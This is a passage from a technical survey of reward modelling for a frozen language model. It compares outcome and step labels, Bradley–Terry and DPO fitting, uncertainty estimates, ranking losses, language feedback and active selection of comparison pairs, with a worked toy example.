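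Both papers extend their results to pairwise preferences between outputs. Ren and Xie replace least squares with a logistic fit and keep the same leading dependence on H and C_sa, multiplied by constants that describe the judge. These constants can be enormous because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge almost always prefers an output that is far better, and its choices would barely change if that output were better still. If 20 steps can each add one unit of utility, the required number of comparisons is multiplied by nearly a billion. Jia and colleagues' bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of utility, which they attribute to the Bradley–Terry model rather than to a weakness in their proof. These guarantees are therefore useful only when the judge still sometimes prefers the worse output in the most unequal pairs.

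### When every step has to succeed

A proof with one invalid step is invalid. Utility in tasks like this is closer to a product than a sum, because each step scores 1 or 0 and the output scores 1 only if every step does. Ren and Xie prove that the number of outcome labels needed for this kind of utility can grow as 2^H, even when C_sa is at most 2.

Suppose a frozen model writes three steps, choosing A or B with equal probability at each. One letter is right at each position, so only one of the eight possible outputs is acceptable, in this case BAB. If the model writes AAB, an outcome label of "rejected" rules out that output and leaves seven candidates. If the judge instead reported that two steps were right, three candidates would remain (BAB, ABB and AAA). Process labels of wrong, right and right would identify BAB.

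With more steps, rejections carry almost no information. By Ren and Xie's bound, a learner needs more than 2^(H−2) labelled outputs to guarantee an expected shortfall below 1/8. This threshold is two outputs for three steps and 262,144 for twenty. Ren and Xie measure the difficulty with a coefficient κ, which compares how much two sets of step rewards differ with how much their outcomes differ. The rewards that make BAB right differ at every step from those that make ABA right, but only two of the eight outcomes differ, so κ is at least 12. The same calculation for twenty steps gives a lower bound of more than ten million. They prove that the required number of outputs is polynomial in H when κ is moderate and a companion coefficient shows that step-by-step planning also preserves the differences between rewards.

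This barrier matters less for a competent model than the theorem might suggest. It is so high in the example because the model flips a coin at each of twenty steps and succeeds about once in a million attempts. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, gets all twenty right 36% of the time. It would produce an acceptable output in about three draws, and a checker would recognise it. The exponential barrier remains for problems that the frozen model almost never solves, which are also the ones where a better way of choosing among its outputs would be most valuable.

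### What this means for text

The gap between C_sa and C∞ depended on the state leaving out most of what came before. For text, the state is usually the whole prefix, so the last state and the last token determine the entire output, and the ratio for that pair is the one that defines C∞. The ratio for a shorter prefix is a weighted average of the ratios for its completions, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and C_sa equals C∞. In the toy model of the earlier sections, the policy that always answers BB has a ratio of only 1/0.2 = 5 after the first token but reaches C∞ = 50 after the second. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of direct preference optimisation that, at the level of tokens, step-level coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole outputs.

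If every prefix is its own state, dividing an output into tokens gains nothing statistically. The step-level theorem then gives a worse bound than treating the whole output as one action. With one action, H = 1, and the same formula gives √(C∞ · log(|R|/δ)/n), without the factor H^(3/2).

Any improvement requires sharing information across prefixes, which a restricted class of reward functions can do. In the example of 20 coin flips, suppose the reward model adds up one number per position, depending on the letter there. Its error on any output is then a constant c plus a term +b_h or −b_h for each position h. The squared error averaged over the frozen model's outputs is c² + b₁² + … + b₂₀². The error on a single output is a sum of 21 terms, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its square is at most 21 times that average. If the reward model could instead give every output an unrelated score,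 all of its error could fall on one output, and the factor would be 2^20. With the same data and labels and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the worst possible error on a single output is 0.46 for the additive reward model and more than 100 for the unrestricted one.

The other possibility is to replace the prefix with a summary. For a mathematical solution, this might be a list of the results established so far, so that two solutions with the same results in different words count as the same state. The reward for the next step must then depend only on the summary and that step, and the frozen model's choice of next step must depend only on the summary. The second condition is hard to meet because a language model's next token depends on wording and layout as well as content. If the utility rewards consistent spelling, one extra bit recording whether the spelling so far is British or American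 would be enough to determine the rewards, but not to predict how the model continues.

A neural reward model lies between the extremes. It reads the whole text, so it need not treat two prefixes alike, but what it learns about one answer carries over to similar ones. Ren and Xie mention that coverage could be tested against only the functions in the reward class, as the calculation with 21 terms does. Nobody can do that calculation by hand for a large network, so these theorems don't establish whether outcome labels are nearly as good as process labels for a particular reward model. They suggest that the answer depends on how the model generalises between outputs, and much less on how finely we divide the text.

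### Making step labels from outcome labels

With a frozen model and an outcome judge, a researcher can produce step labels without asking anybody to mark steps. The researcher has the model finish the output several times from each prefix, gets a label for each result from the judge, and averages the labels. The average after a step estimates that step's Q-value, which is the expected final utility if the same model continues from there. Subtracting the expected utility just before the step gives the step's advantage.

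Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step with its advantage leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever model completes the outputs, whereas rewarding it with its Q-value can lead to a worse policy. Their counterexample has two steps. The first step leads to state b or c and gives no reward. The second gives a reward of 1 or 0 from b, and 2/3 or 1/2 from c. The highest possible total reward is therefore 1, reached through b. The model that completes the outputs goes to b and always takes the worse option at the second step.

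Under this model, going to b has a Q-value of 0 and going to c has a Q-value of 1/2. The better second step has a Q-value of 1 at b and 2/3 at c. The Q-values sum to 1 through b and 7/6 through c, so a learner that maximises the sum chooses c and earns 2/3 instead of 1. The sum counts the same reward twice, because the expected reward of 1/2 after choosing c is included at the first step and again as part of the 2/3 at the second.

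Advantages avoid the double counting. Going to c has an advantage of 1/2, and the better option there adds only its improvement over the model's average from c, 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, which gives the correct total of 2/3. For text this is potential-based shaping again, with the average prefix value as the potential. Q-values cause this problem only when a learner adds them across steps. A search procedure that compares possible next steps from one prefix would rank them identically using Q-values or advantages, because each step's advantage is its Q-value minus the same number.

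### Step labels in experiments

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared one label per output with one label per step on grade-school mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two methods led to similar final performance. But per-step labels reduced the number of solutions that reached the right answer by incorrect reasoning, which a check of the final answer can't detect.

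Lightman and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the harder MATH dataset. Their design closely matches the frozen-model setting, because at each scale a single fixed model wrote every solution and they did not train it with reinforcement learning. They trained reward models on the solutions and tested each one by how often the solution it scored highest out of N had the correct answer (best-of-N). For the process labels, people marked each line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, giving about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat the outcome-trained model at every N they tried, and its lead grew with N.

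Both reward models also chose among 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The process-trained model got 72.9% right and the outcome-trained model 63.8%. Taking the most common answer, without a reward model, got 61.3%.

The two models' training data differed a lot. The outcome-trained model learned from about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the labelers who supplied the process labels had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly. So Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used their best process-trained model instead of humans to label solutions, and trained the smaller models on the same solutions, up to 200 per problem, changing only the labels. Process labels gave better results at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model also worked noticeably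 better than checking the final answer, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by luck. Part of the advantage of process labels over answer-checking therefore came from more accurate labels rather than from labeling each step.

The process labels in this study contained less information than their number suggests, because Lightman and colleagues used them only up to the first mistake. For a correct solution, both kinds of label indicate that every step is right, and for an incorrect one the process labels add only the location of the first mistake. A 20-step solution has 21 possibilities (a first mistake at any step, or none), so its process labels carry at most 4.4 bits, compared with one bit for an outcome label. Lightman and colleagues also argue that without an answer key, finding out whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first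 mistake. In that case, recording the location takes the judge little extra work, and there isn't much reason to discard it.

Jia and colleagues, who found that outcome labels are statistically almost as good as step labels, suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information. They point to DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a reasoning model trained directly on outcomes. But their result allows for polynomial factors in H, so a factor of 20 or 400 is consistent with it and would easily account for the gap in the controlled comparison. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the mathematics task, which is closer to the case where every step has to succeed than to a sum of rewards.

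Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that process labels become a necessity in long chains of reasoning. The argument summarises a partial solution by its meaning and assumes that each later step blurs the difference between a good state and a bad one, leaving at most a fraction η of it. (The measure of difference is the χ²-divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.) If a good and a bad version of a step start out with a difference of Δ², then n outcome labels can tell them apart only if the step is within about

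ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end. With a million labels and Δ² = 0.1, this horizon is 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 for η = 0.7. Labels at intermediate checkpoints help because each step then only has to be within reach of the next checkpoint. If every step blurs equally, even spacing is best.

The formula is correct under its assumptions, but it is less worrying if only the final outcome matters. In this model, early steps are hard to judge because they hardly affect the result. At the 110-step horizon, the same inequality implies that choosing the good version of the step over the bad one changes the chance of success by less than 0.05 percentage points. Many such effects could still add up, and an early step could matter more with a better model that doesn't erase its effects. But as long as the frozen model writes the rest, misjudging any one of these steps barely lowers the chance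 of success.

Emadi's experiments did not test the main prediction on language models. They confirmed the exponential decay and the horizon on synthetic chains, where the blurring rate was known in advance. The tests on real reasoning used grade-school mathematics problems and addressed other points. In one test, 8 of 50 chains of reasoning had at least 80% of their steps correct but still ended in a wrong answer, so a reward model that averages step scores would have rated them highly. Lightman and colleagues had avoided this problem by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. In another test, the outcomes of repeated attempts from the same starting point had a correlation of about 0.49, so together they gave no more information than about two independent attempts. This limits what a researcher can learn about problems in general by sampling one of them repeatedly.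 It matters less for estimating the value of a particular prefix, because separate draws from a frozen model are independent given that prefix.

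## Fitting a utility to sampled comparisons

A comparison contains less information than a score, because the judge reports only which of two outputs is better. The usual way to recover a utility from such choices is maximum likelihood, which picks the û that makes the recorded choices most probable. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used this method to train neural networks on people's comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and Stiennon and colleagues applied it to written summaries in 2020. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the 2017 use of the Bradley–Terry rule to the Luce–Shepard choice rule from psychology, under which people pick each option with probability proportional to the value they attach to it.

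Engineers fit û to most of the judge's choices between the frozen model's outputs and hold back the rest to test it. Many teams save money by reusing public comparisons of other models' outputs, but û may then be unreliable on the outputs it has to score. Rafailov and colleagues reduce this mismatch by first training the reference model on the preferred answers, which isn't possible if the model's weights must stay fixed.

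### The likelihood and its gradient

Write y_w for the output that won a comparison and y_l for the one that lost. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(û(x,y_w) − û(x,y_l)). Maximising the product of these probabilities over n comparisons is the same as minimising

L(û) = −(1/n) · Σ log σ(û(x,y_w) − û(x,y_l)).

Let d be the winner's score minus the loser's in one comparison. The derivative of −log σ(d) is −(1 − σ(d)), so a gradient step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − σ(d), the probability that the current û gave to the option the judge rejected. This factor is 0.05 if û gave the judge's choice a probability of 0.95, and 0.95, or 19 times as large, if û gave it 0.05. Choices that were unlikely under û change the estimate most because the same increase in probability raises their likelihood by a larger factor. Going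 from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the likelihood, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only about 6%. Wrong labels are also unlikely under an otherwise accurate û, so they have a large effect on the estimate too.

In the toy model, suppose AA beats AB in 73 of 100 comparisons. The log-likelihood of a utility difference d is 73 · log σ(d) + 27 · log(1 − σ(d)), and its derivative is 73 − 100 · σ(d). The derivative is zero when σ(d) = 0.73, so the estimate is log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, close to the true difference of 1. At this estimate, each of AA's 73 wins adds 0.27 to the derivative and each of its 27 losses subtracts 0.73, so the two totals, about 19.7 each, cancel.

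If AA had won all 100 comparisons, the likelihood would keep rising with d, so d would have no finite estimate. Real datasets would nearly always have this problem if every output had a separate score, because most outputs appear in only one comparison. Sports leagues and chatbot leaderboards can estimate separate scores because the same competitors meet repeatedly. Sun and colleagues cite a leaderboard with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. A reward model has to share information between outputs, so that a choice between two answers also affects the scores of similar ones.

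Other losses can also work. Sun and colleagues point out that best-of-N depends only on how the outputs are ranked, so the score can be any increasing function of the utility. They train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single output whether it won its comparison, and use the log-odds as the score. They compared this method with Bradley–Terry on two dialogue datasets and six base models, using preference labels from a strong reward model with errors added. The classifiers generally picked better answers out of 500, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, which is at the low end of the 5% to 38% they consider realistic for people.

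However, the classifier's scores are not on the Bradley–Terry scale. If every output in the toy model is compared with random outputs from the frozen model, a perfect classifier scores AA 0.94 higher than AB and BB 0.94 higher than AA, although both true gaps are 1. Best-of-N would be unaffected because it uses only the ranking, but the tilted distribution would be slightly too flat because it uses exp(û/β).

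### Testing on held-out pairs

The usual test of û is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the judge's choice the higher score. Noise in the choices limits this accuracy. Even the true utilities predict the winner between AA and AB only 73% of the time, so a reward model with 73% accuracy on that pair may be perfect. The held-out loss is a more demanding test because it also gets worse when the order is right but the gaps between scores are too large or too small.

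Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how well û picks from a larger set. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected sets of four answers to the same task in different styles, such as terse and formal or long and casual, and paired each answer with a prompt that only that answer suits. Among 24 reward models, the best accuracy was 70% on pairs, where guessing gives 50%, but only 49% when the right answer had to rank first out of four, where guessing gives 25%. Language models wrote both the answers and the prompts, so the benchmark measures whether a reward model follows a preference implied by the prompt much more than whether it predicts what people like.

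### Choosing a form for û

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features, û(x,y) = w · h(x,y), where w is a list of weights and h(x,y) is the frozen model's hidden representation, the list of numbers it computes after reading the prompt and the output. Fitting w is logistic regression on the difference h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l), which computers solve quickly and reliably. Computing h(x,y) requires access to the model's internal state. If the interface returns only text, an open model can supply the features instead.

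Razin and colleagues work out what one gradient step on a comparison does to the score of some other output ȳ to a prompt x̄. The score changes by

η · (1 − σ(d)) · h(x̄,ȳ) · [h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l)],

where η is the step size. An output therefore gains if its representation is more aligned with the winner's than with the loser's, even if it has no words in common with either. The weakness is that û can only add up what the features contain. If the toy model's features were "the first token is A" and "the second token is A", no weights could reward matching tokens. A third feature for "the tokens match" would allow an exact fit, as would a small neural network in place of the weighted sum.

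Training a whole network is more flexible. Engineers copy a language model, replace the layer that produces next-token probabilities with one that produces a single number, and adjust all the weights to reduce the loss. They can copy any open model, so they need only interface access to the frozen model. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) compared this approach with training a small network on frozen features. Each reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons and picked the best of 16 answers, and a stronger reward model graded the picks. The fully trained network, with 8 billion parameters, scored 1.49 on dialogue and 0.69 on Reddit summaries, while the small network scored 1.43 and 0.78. With eight times as much data, including new answers written by a language model, full training scored higher on both dialogue (1.93 against 1.73) and summaries (1.23 against 1.11).

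Some reward models compare two outputs and predict the winner without scoring either, so choosing among many outputs requires a tournament. Others are language models prompted to judge, and their accuracy depends heavily on how the score is extracted. In Zhou and Li's tests, Qwen2.5-7B ranked 67% of pairs correctly as a verifier but only 44% when it graded each answer separately. The 44% is below chance, probably because separate grades often tie and the benchmark counts a tie as an error.

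### The log-ratio of a trained copy

In DPO, the reward model is the log-ratio between a trained copy of the frozen model and the original. Its loss comes from the formula for the tilted distribution, rearranged as

u(x,y) = β · log(π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two utilities for the same prompt, so the intractable Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore replace π_β with a trainable copy π_θ and put the log-ratios straight into the loss:

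L(π_θ) = −(1/n) · Σ log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Each gradient update is weighted, as before, by the probability given to the choice the judge didn't make, but the update now makes y_w more likely and y_l less likely. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate. As with token rewards, the log-ratio form can represent every utility up to a constant for each prompt.

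DPO keeps the model that produced the samples fixed but changes the weights of a copy, which becomes both a reward model and a new policy. Computing the reward requires the probabilities that both models assign to an output, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

The loss constrains only the ratios between outputs that judges compared. To fit AA's 73 wins out of 100 at β = 1, the copy has to make AA 2.7 times as likely as AB. Probabilities of 0.584 and 0.216 do this, but so do 0.073 and 0.027, which leave 0.90 for the uncompared outputs BA and BB. Training starts from the frozen model's probabilities, which makes the smaller change more likely, but the loss doesn't require it.

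A log-ratio and a network with a scalar output generalise differently, even when both start from the same language model and are trained on the same comparisons.

| Test | Scalar output | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or disagreement, wording seen in training | 100% | 100% |
| The same answers, paraphrased | 100% | 2% |
| Recognising Hamiltonian cycles in new graphs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Diverse styles, pairs | 62.7% | 55.4% |
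| Diverse styles, best of four | 39.3% | 31.1% |

The first three rows come from Razin and colleagues. The last two come from Zhou and Li, who tested two Tulu 3 reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

The 2% accuracy on paraphrases is far worse than guessing. A simplified case with one-word answers explains part of it. Suppose "yes" beats "no" in training, and only the layer that turns representations into token probabilities can change. Each gradient step raises the raw score of "yes" and lowers that of "no". Every other word keeps its raw score, so the probabilities of "sure" and "nope" change by the same factor and their log-ratios stay tied. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen words therefore stays at 50%. A scalar output on the same fixed representations can rank "sure" above "nope" if the model represents them much as it does "yes" and "no". In longer answers, the effects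 of different tokens interact, and training on a winning answer can lower the score of its paraphrase.

Log-ratios do badly, but probably not because the copy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. One test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding such a cycle is much harder than checking one, and the log-ratio model recognised nearly all of them even though it could not generate any.

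The gap was smaller with ordinary chat data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on general conversations, starting from six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The scalar models did better more often on new conversations and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, the log-ratio models did as well or better. This evidence therefore favours a scalar output if û only has to rank a frozen model's answers to familiar kinds of prompt, where the wording varies more than the subject.

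### Stretching a small set of comparisons

If comparisons are scarce, one can make artificial ones. Tao and colleagues generate new hidden representations directly, which is faster than having one language model write more answers and another judge them. They train a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses each representation (here to 16 numbers) and reconstructs it, with an extra training term that pushes winners and losers apart. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers and decompressing them gives a new representation close to the original. Each new representation gets the same winner or loser label as its original, and the researchers train a small reward network on all the representations.

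With 1,000 real comparisons expanded eightfold, this method raised the dialogue score from 1.43 to about 2.2 and the summary score from 0.78 to about 1.5. It beat the fully trained network that learned from generated text, even though a well-trained reward model had labelled that text, and it took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2.

The method assumes that a preference still holds after small changes to the representation, and it gets no new information from a judge. The results depend on the size of those changes. At fourfold expansion on dialogue, a noise variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, compared with 1.63 at 0.001 and 1.51 at 1. Sampling from a Gaussian fitted to the representations, without the autoencoder, made the reward model worse than no expansion. Another reward model assigned the scores, so human judges might see smaller gains.

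### Uncertainty and grades

A single score hides how much evidence is behind it. In the toy fit, the standard error of the estimated difference is 1/√(100 × 0.73 × 0.27) ≈ 0.23, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 1.44. For a weighted sum of features, let z_i be the difference in features in comparison i and p_i the fitted probability that its winner wins. The variance of a predicted difference z · w is then approximately

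zᵀ · [Σ p_i(1 − p_i) · z_i z_iᵀ]⁻¹ · z.

The variance is large when two outputs differ in a way that few comparisons tested. A Bayesian version adds a prior to the matrix in brackets, which keeps the variance finite even for differences that no comparison tested.

This matrix is too big to handle for a network with billions of weights. A common substitute is an ensemble of reward models trained from different random starts or on different subsets of the data. The spread of their scores indicates how uncertain û is. But the models usually share the same pretrained representations and the same judges, so they can all agree and still be wrong.

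Another option is to have one model predict a whole distribution of scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) prompts a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 9 and reads off the probability it gives to each digit. Writing p(s|y) for the probability of rating s, the chance that y_w beats y_l is

P = Σ_s p(s|y_w) · Σ_{t<s} p(t|y_l),

and training maximises the logarithm of this. The final score is the average rating. On the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss did 1.1% to 2.1% worse across the benchmarks.

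The paper proposes using the width of the distribution as a measure of confidence, and two peaks as a sign that judges disagree. Comparisons alone support this only weakly. AA's 73 wins out of 100 fit equally well if AB always rates 5 while AA rates 9 with probability 0.73 and 1 otherwise, or if AA always rates 5 while AB rates 1 with probability 0.73 and 9 otherwise, so the data do not determine which answer is controversial. Comparisons with other outputs would reduce this ambiguity, but most outputs have none.

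The same paper provides some of the missing information by adding grades of good, normal or bad, and trains the model to put its probability on scores of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 accordingly. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, adding grades reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 percentage points with comparisons alone to 5.2. The untrained Qwen model had a gap of 26.7, but the paper gives no figure for a Bradley–Terry model, so these results don't show that predicting a distribution improves calibration.

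Whether grades improve the ranking depends on their quality. Human grades for 31,000 role-playing answers raised the average over four measures of ranking and selection from 68.1 to 70.2. A Bradley–Terry model with a margin term scored 67.9. For general data, where an AI did most of the grading, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1 to 67.3 on questions with checkable answers but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench.

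### Rankings and strength of preference

A judge who sees several outputs can rank them. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best output, then of the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing an output is proportional to exp(u). In the toy model, the ranking BB, AA, AB has probability e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.49. The logarithm of this product replaces log σ in the loss, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version for DPO.

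*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies the same Plackett–Luce formula to comparisons instead of outputs. The strength of a preference can be inferred from indirect signs, as well as by asking judges directly or asking what they would pay for the better answer. For example, people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. But some people are faster than others, so the method ranks comparisons by strength only within a group, such as those made by one person. Each comparison has the value û(y_w) − û(y_l) in the formula, and an artificial entry with value 0 is ranked last. The likelihood is high only if every winner outscores its loser, and by more where the preference looks stronger. For a group with a single comparison, the loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss.

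On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched Bradley–Terry using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. On real answers, its results depended on which measure of preference strength it used. The MultiPref dataset has judgements from 227 crowdworkers, with four for each comparison. Using agreement among the four as the measure improved the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and the method matched Bradley–Terry's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the workers' own ratings of each preference as slight or clear improved the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times worked poorly, perhaps because the workers also had to fill in categories and justifications.

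Measuring agreement takes four judgements per pair, which could instead have labelled four different pairs. The ordinary loss can also use some of the information in that agreement if every vote enters as a separate comparison. A 3–1 vote then pulls the difference between the two scores towards log 3 ≈ 1.1, while a 4–0 vote keeps pushing the scores apart. When Bradley–Terry trained for the same three passes over the data, even random strengths beat it on MultiPref's own test set, which suggests that part of the gain there came from less overfitting. Random strengths had no such advantage on RewardBench 2, so the improvement there is better evidence that preference strength helps.

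### Feedback in words

People can also say what is wrong with an answer. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this could help when a solution has L steps, each with |S| options, and only one solution is right. They measure difficulty as roughly the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier attempts does not determine the value of the next one. The last column applies their formulas, without constants, to 20 steps with two options each.

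| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty | 20 steps, two options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | \|S\|^L | 1,048,576 |
| Position of the first mistake | \|S\| · L | 40 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 20 |
| The complete right solution | 1 | 1 |

The theory assumes that the learner can tell whether a possible explanation of the task is consistent with the judge's remarks, and that those remarks fit the true explanation best on average. In practice, the learner can misread a remark, which can permanently rule out good answers.

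*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* by Li, Jiang and Li (2026) addresses this problem with TRACE, a method that treats the user's wishes as a set of hidden requirements. If a user rejects a film with "I wanted something from the 90s", TRACE proposes the requirement "made in the 1990s" and generates several recommendations that satisfy both it and the requirements already accepted. TRACE accepts the proposal only if none of the replies to these recommendations contradicts these requirements. A false requirement that each reply exposes with probability 0.3 would survive five replies 17% of the time.

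On a film recommendation task, TRACE satisfied the user in 73% of cases when it could show at most 20 lists of films and in 86% when it could show 60. The best prompting methods reached 42% and 48% with the same feedback. Most of the difference came from testing each requirement before accepting it. Under the default settings, TRACE reached 90%, while the best method that accepted each requirement immediately reached 23%. When the researchers replaced half of the extracted requirements with wrong ones, TRACE reached 60% and the best immediate-acceptance method reached 8%.

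TRACE depends heavily on recognising contradictions. In a version that learned only from contradictions, replacing the rule-based detector with a language model cut the share of runs that ever found a suitable list from 57% to 21%. The method also learns requirements for one user's request, whereas a reward model applies to new prompts. Requirements also don't rank the answers that meet them. In the toy model, "the tokens should match" rules out AB and BA at once but doesn't show that BB is better than AA, which a few comparisons would show.

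Knowing the requirements is also of limited use if the frozen model can't meet them. On 50 travel-planning requests, Li and colleagues ran TRACE with two models writing the plans. It found all the user's requirements in 84% of cases with Qwen3-4B and 86% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only 16% of Qwen's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek's.

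## Choosing which outputs to compare

If the judge compares pairs of outputs as the frozen model produces them, many labels are wasted. In the toy model, two independent draws give the same output with probability 0.40² + 0.40² + 0.18² + 0.02² ≈ 0.35, and comparing an output with itself gives no information about the utility. Out of 1,000 random pairs, about 353 would be identical, 320 would be AA against AB, 288 would be BA against one of those two, and only 39 would be BB, the best output, against something else.

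Suppose we give each of the four outputs its own score and fit the scores by maximum likelihood. After these 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the difference between AA and AB would be about 0.11. For BB and AA it would be about 0.43, nearly half the true gap of 1. If we spread the 1,000 comparisons equally over the six pairs of different outputs, both standard errors would be about 0.13. With random pairs, we would need about 10,000 comparisons to measure the gap between BB and AA that precisely.

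Long answers rarely match word for word, but they often say the same thing. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, and sampled sixteen answers. Two were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between these shows at most which wording the judge prefers. The model also produced "Neutral", and comparing that with "positive" shows which answer the judge thinks is right. Extra answers are usually cheaper than labels, so it can help to generate more than we need and choose which pairs to show the judge.

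### What makes a comparison informative

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) measure informativeness with Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an estimate. Take a reward model that is a weighted sum of features. If two outputs differ by z in their features and one of them wins with probability p, the comparison contributes

p(1 − p) · z zᵀ.

These contributions add up to the matrix M, whose inverse gave the uncertainty of a predicted utility difference in the previous section. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the judge's choice. It is 0.25 when both outputs are equally likely to win and about 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time. Shen and colleagues compare the second case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. The other factor, z zᵀ, is zero if the two outputs have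 the same features.

These factors conflict because outputs with very different features also tend to have very different utilities. For a single feature with an unknown weight, the contribution is largest when the better output wins about 92% of the time. A near-tie is less informative here because the two outputs barely differ in the feature.

Which outputs to compare also depends on what earlier labels have measured. If 10,000 comparisons of AB and BA have split evenly, the judge's next choice between them is still unpredictable, but we would learn almost nothing from it.

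### Rules for choosing pairs

Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics much older than language models, takes all this into account. Its most common version here, D-optimal design, picks the pairs that make the determinant of M as large as possible, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀM⁻¹z.

The best next pair is therefore the one with the largest product of the variance of the judge's choice and the variance of the predicted utility difference. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies this rule one comparison at a time, and also uses it to choose among judges who differ in how reliably their choices follow the utility. For a neural reward model, Shen and colleagues use the last hidden layer as the features and retrain the network after each batch of labels. They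 tested eight selection rules with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the judge. D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results for ranking answers and for choosing the best of 500.

A second approach, often called infomax, uses an ensemble of reward models. Each model predicts the probability that one output beats the other, and the rule picks the pair for which these predictions vary most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a closely related score, the mutual information between the label and the reward model's parameters. This equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every model predicts 0.5, the score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the score is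 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Double Thompson sampling also uses an ensemble, and treats each member as one utility that is plausible given the data. It draws a member at random and picks the output that member scores highest. It then draws more members until one scores a different output highest, and the judge compares the two outputs. In the toy model, once every member scores AB and BA below AA and BB, nearly all the labels come from comparing AA with BB.

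D-optimal design and infomax are used to make the estimated utility accurate for all the candidates, including the bad ones, while Thompson sampling is used to find the best ones. Best-of-N mainly requires finding the best candidates. The tilted distribution requires accurate utilities for every output it produces reasonably often.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim instead to put every pair in the right order. They object that D-optimal design ignores whether a pair's order is already settled. A confidence interval of 1 to 5 for a utility difference settles the order, while a much narrower interval of −0.2 to 0.3 does not, because it includes zero. Their criterion divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its true difference, so near-ties get more labels. An adaptive algorithm has to estimate that difference. Their algorithms improved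 on existing methods in tests of reward-model accuracy and best-of-N.

However, if the aim is only to get good answers from a frozen model, near-ties seem a poor use of labels, because picking the worse of two outputs with almost equal utility loses almost no utility. AB and BA tie exactly, so no number of labels could settle their order. Zhao and Jun's theory has to assume that there are no exact ties. They reply to this kind of objection that a reward model should also rank the answers below the best one. Ranking those answers matters for the tilted distribution, but even there a small error in a utility has only a small effect.

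### Choosing pairs for the final policy

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) evaluate a set of comparisons by the policy trained on it. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, the frozen model first generates a pool of unlabelled answers to each prompt. A design D assigns every pair of answers to the same prompt a probability of being sent to the judge. A copy of the model is then trained on the n labelled pairs with DPO. The best design minimises the copy's expected shortfall in J, the average utility minus the penalty for moving away from the frozen model.

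For a pair e, let d_θ(e) be the utility difference implied by the copy's log-ratios when its parameters are θ. The sensitivity vector

g(e) = ∇_θ d_θ(e)

lists how quickly this difference changes with each parameter. For a linear model it is β times the difference in features. Averaging g(e)g(e)ᵀ over the design gives a matrix Σ_D, which describes how well the comparisons measure each direction in parameter space. A second matrix, I, describes how much a change in each direction alters the best policy's output probabilities. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall is at most a constant times

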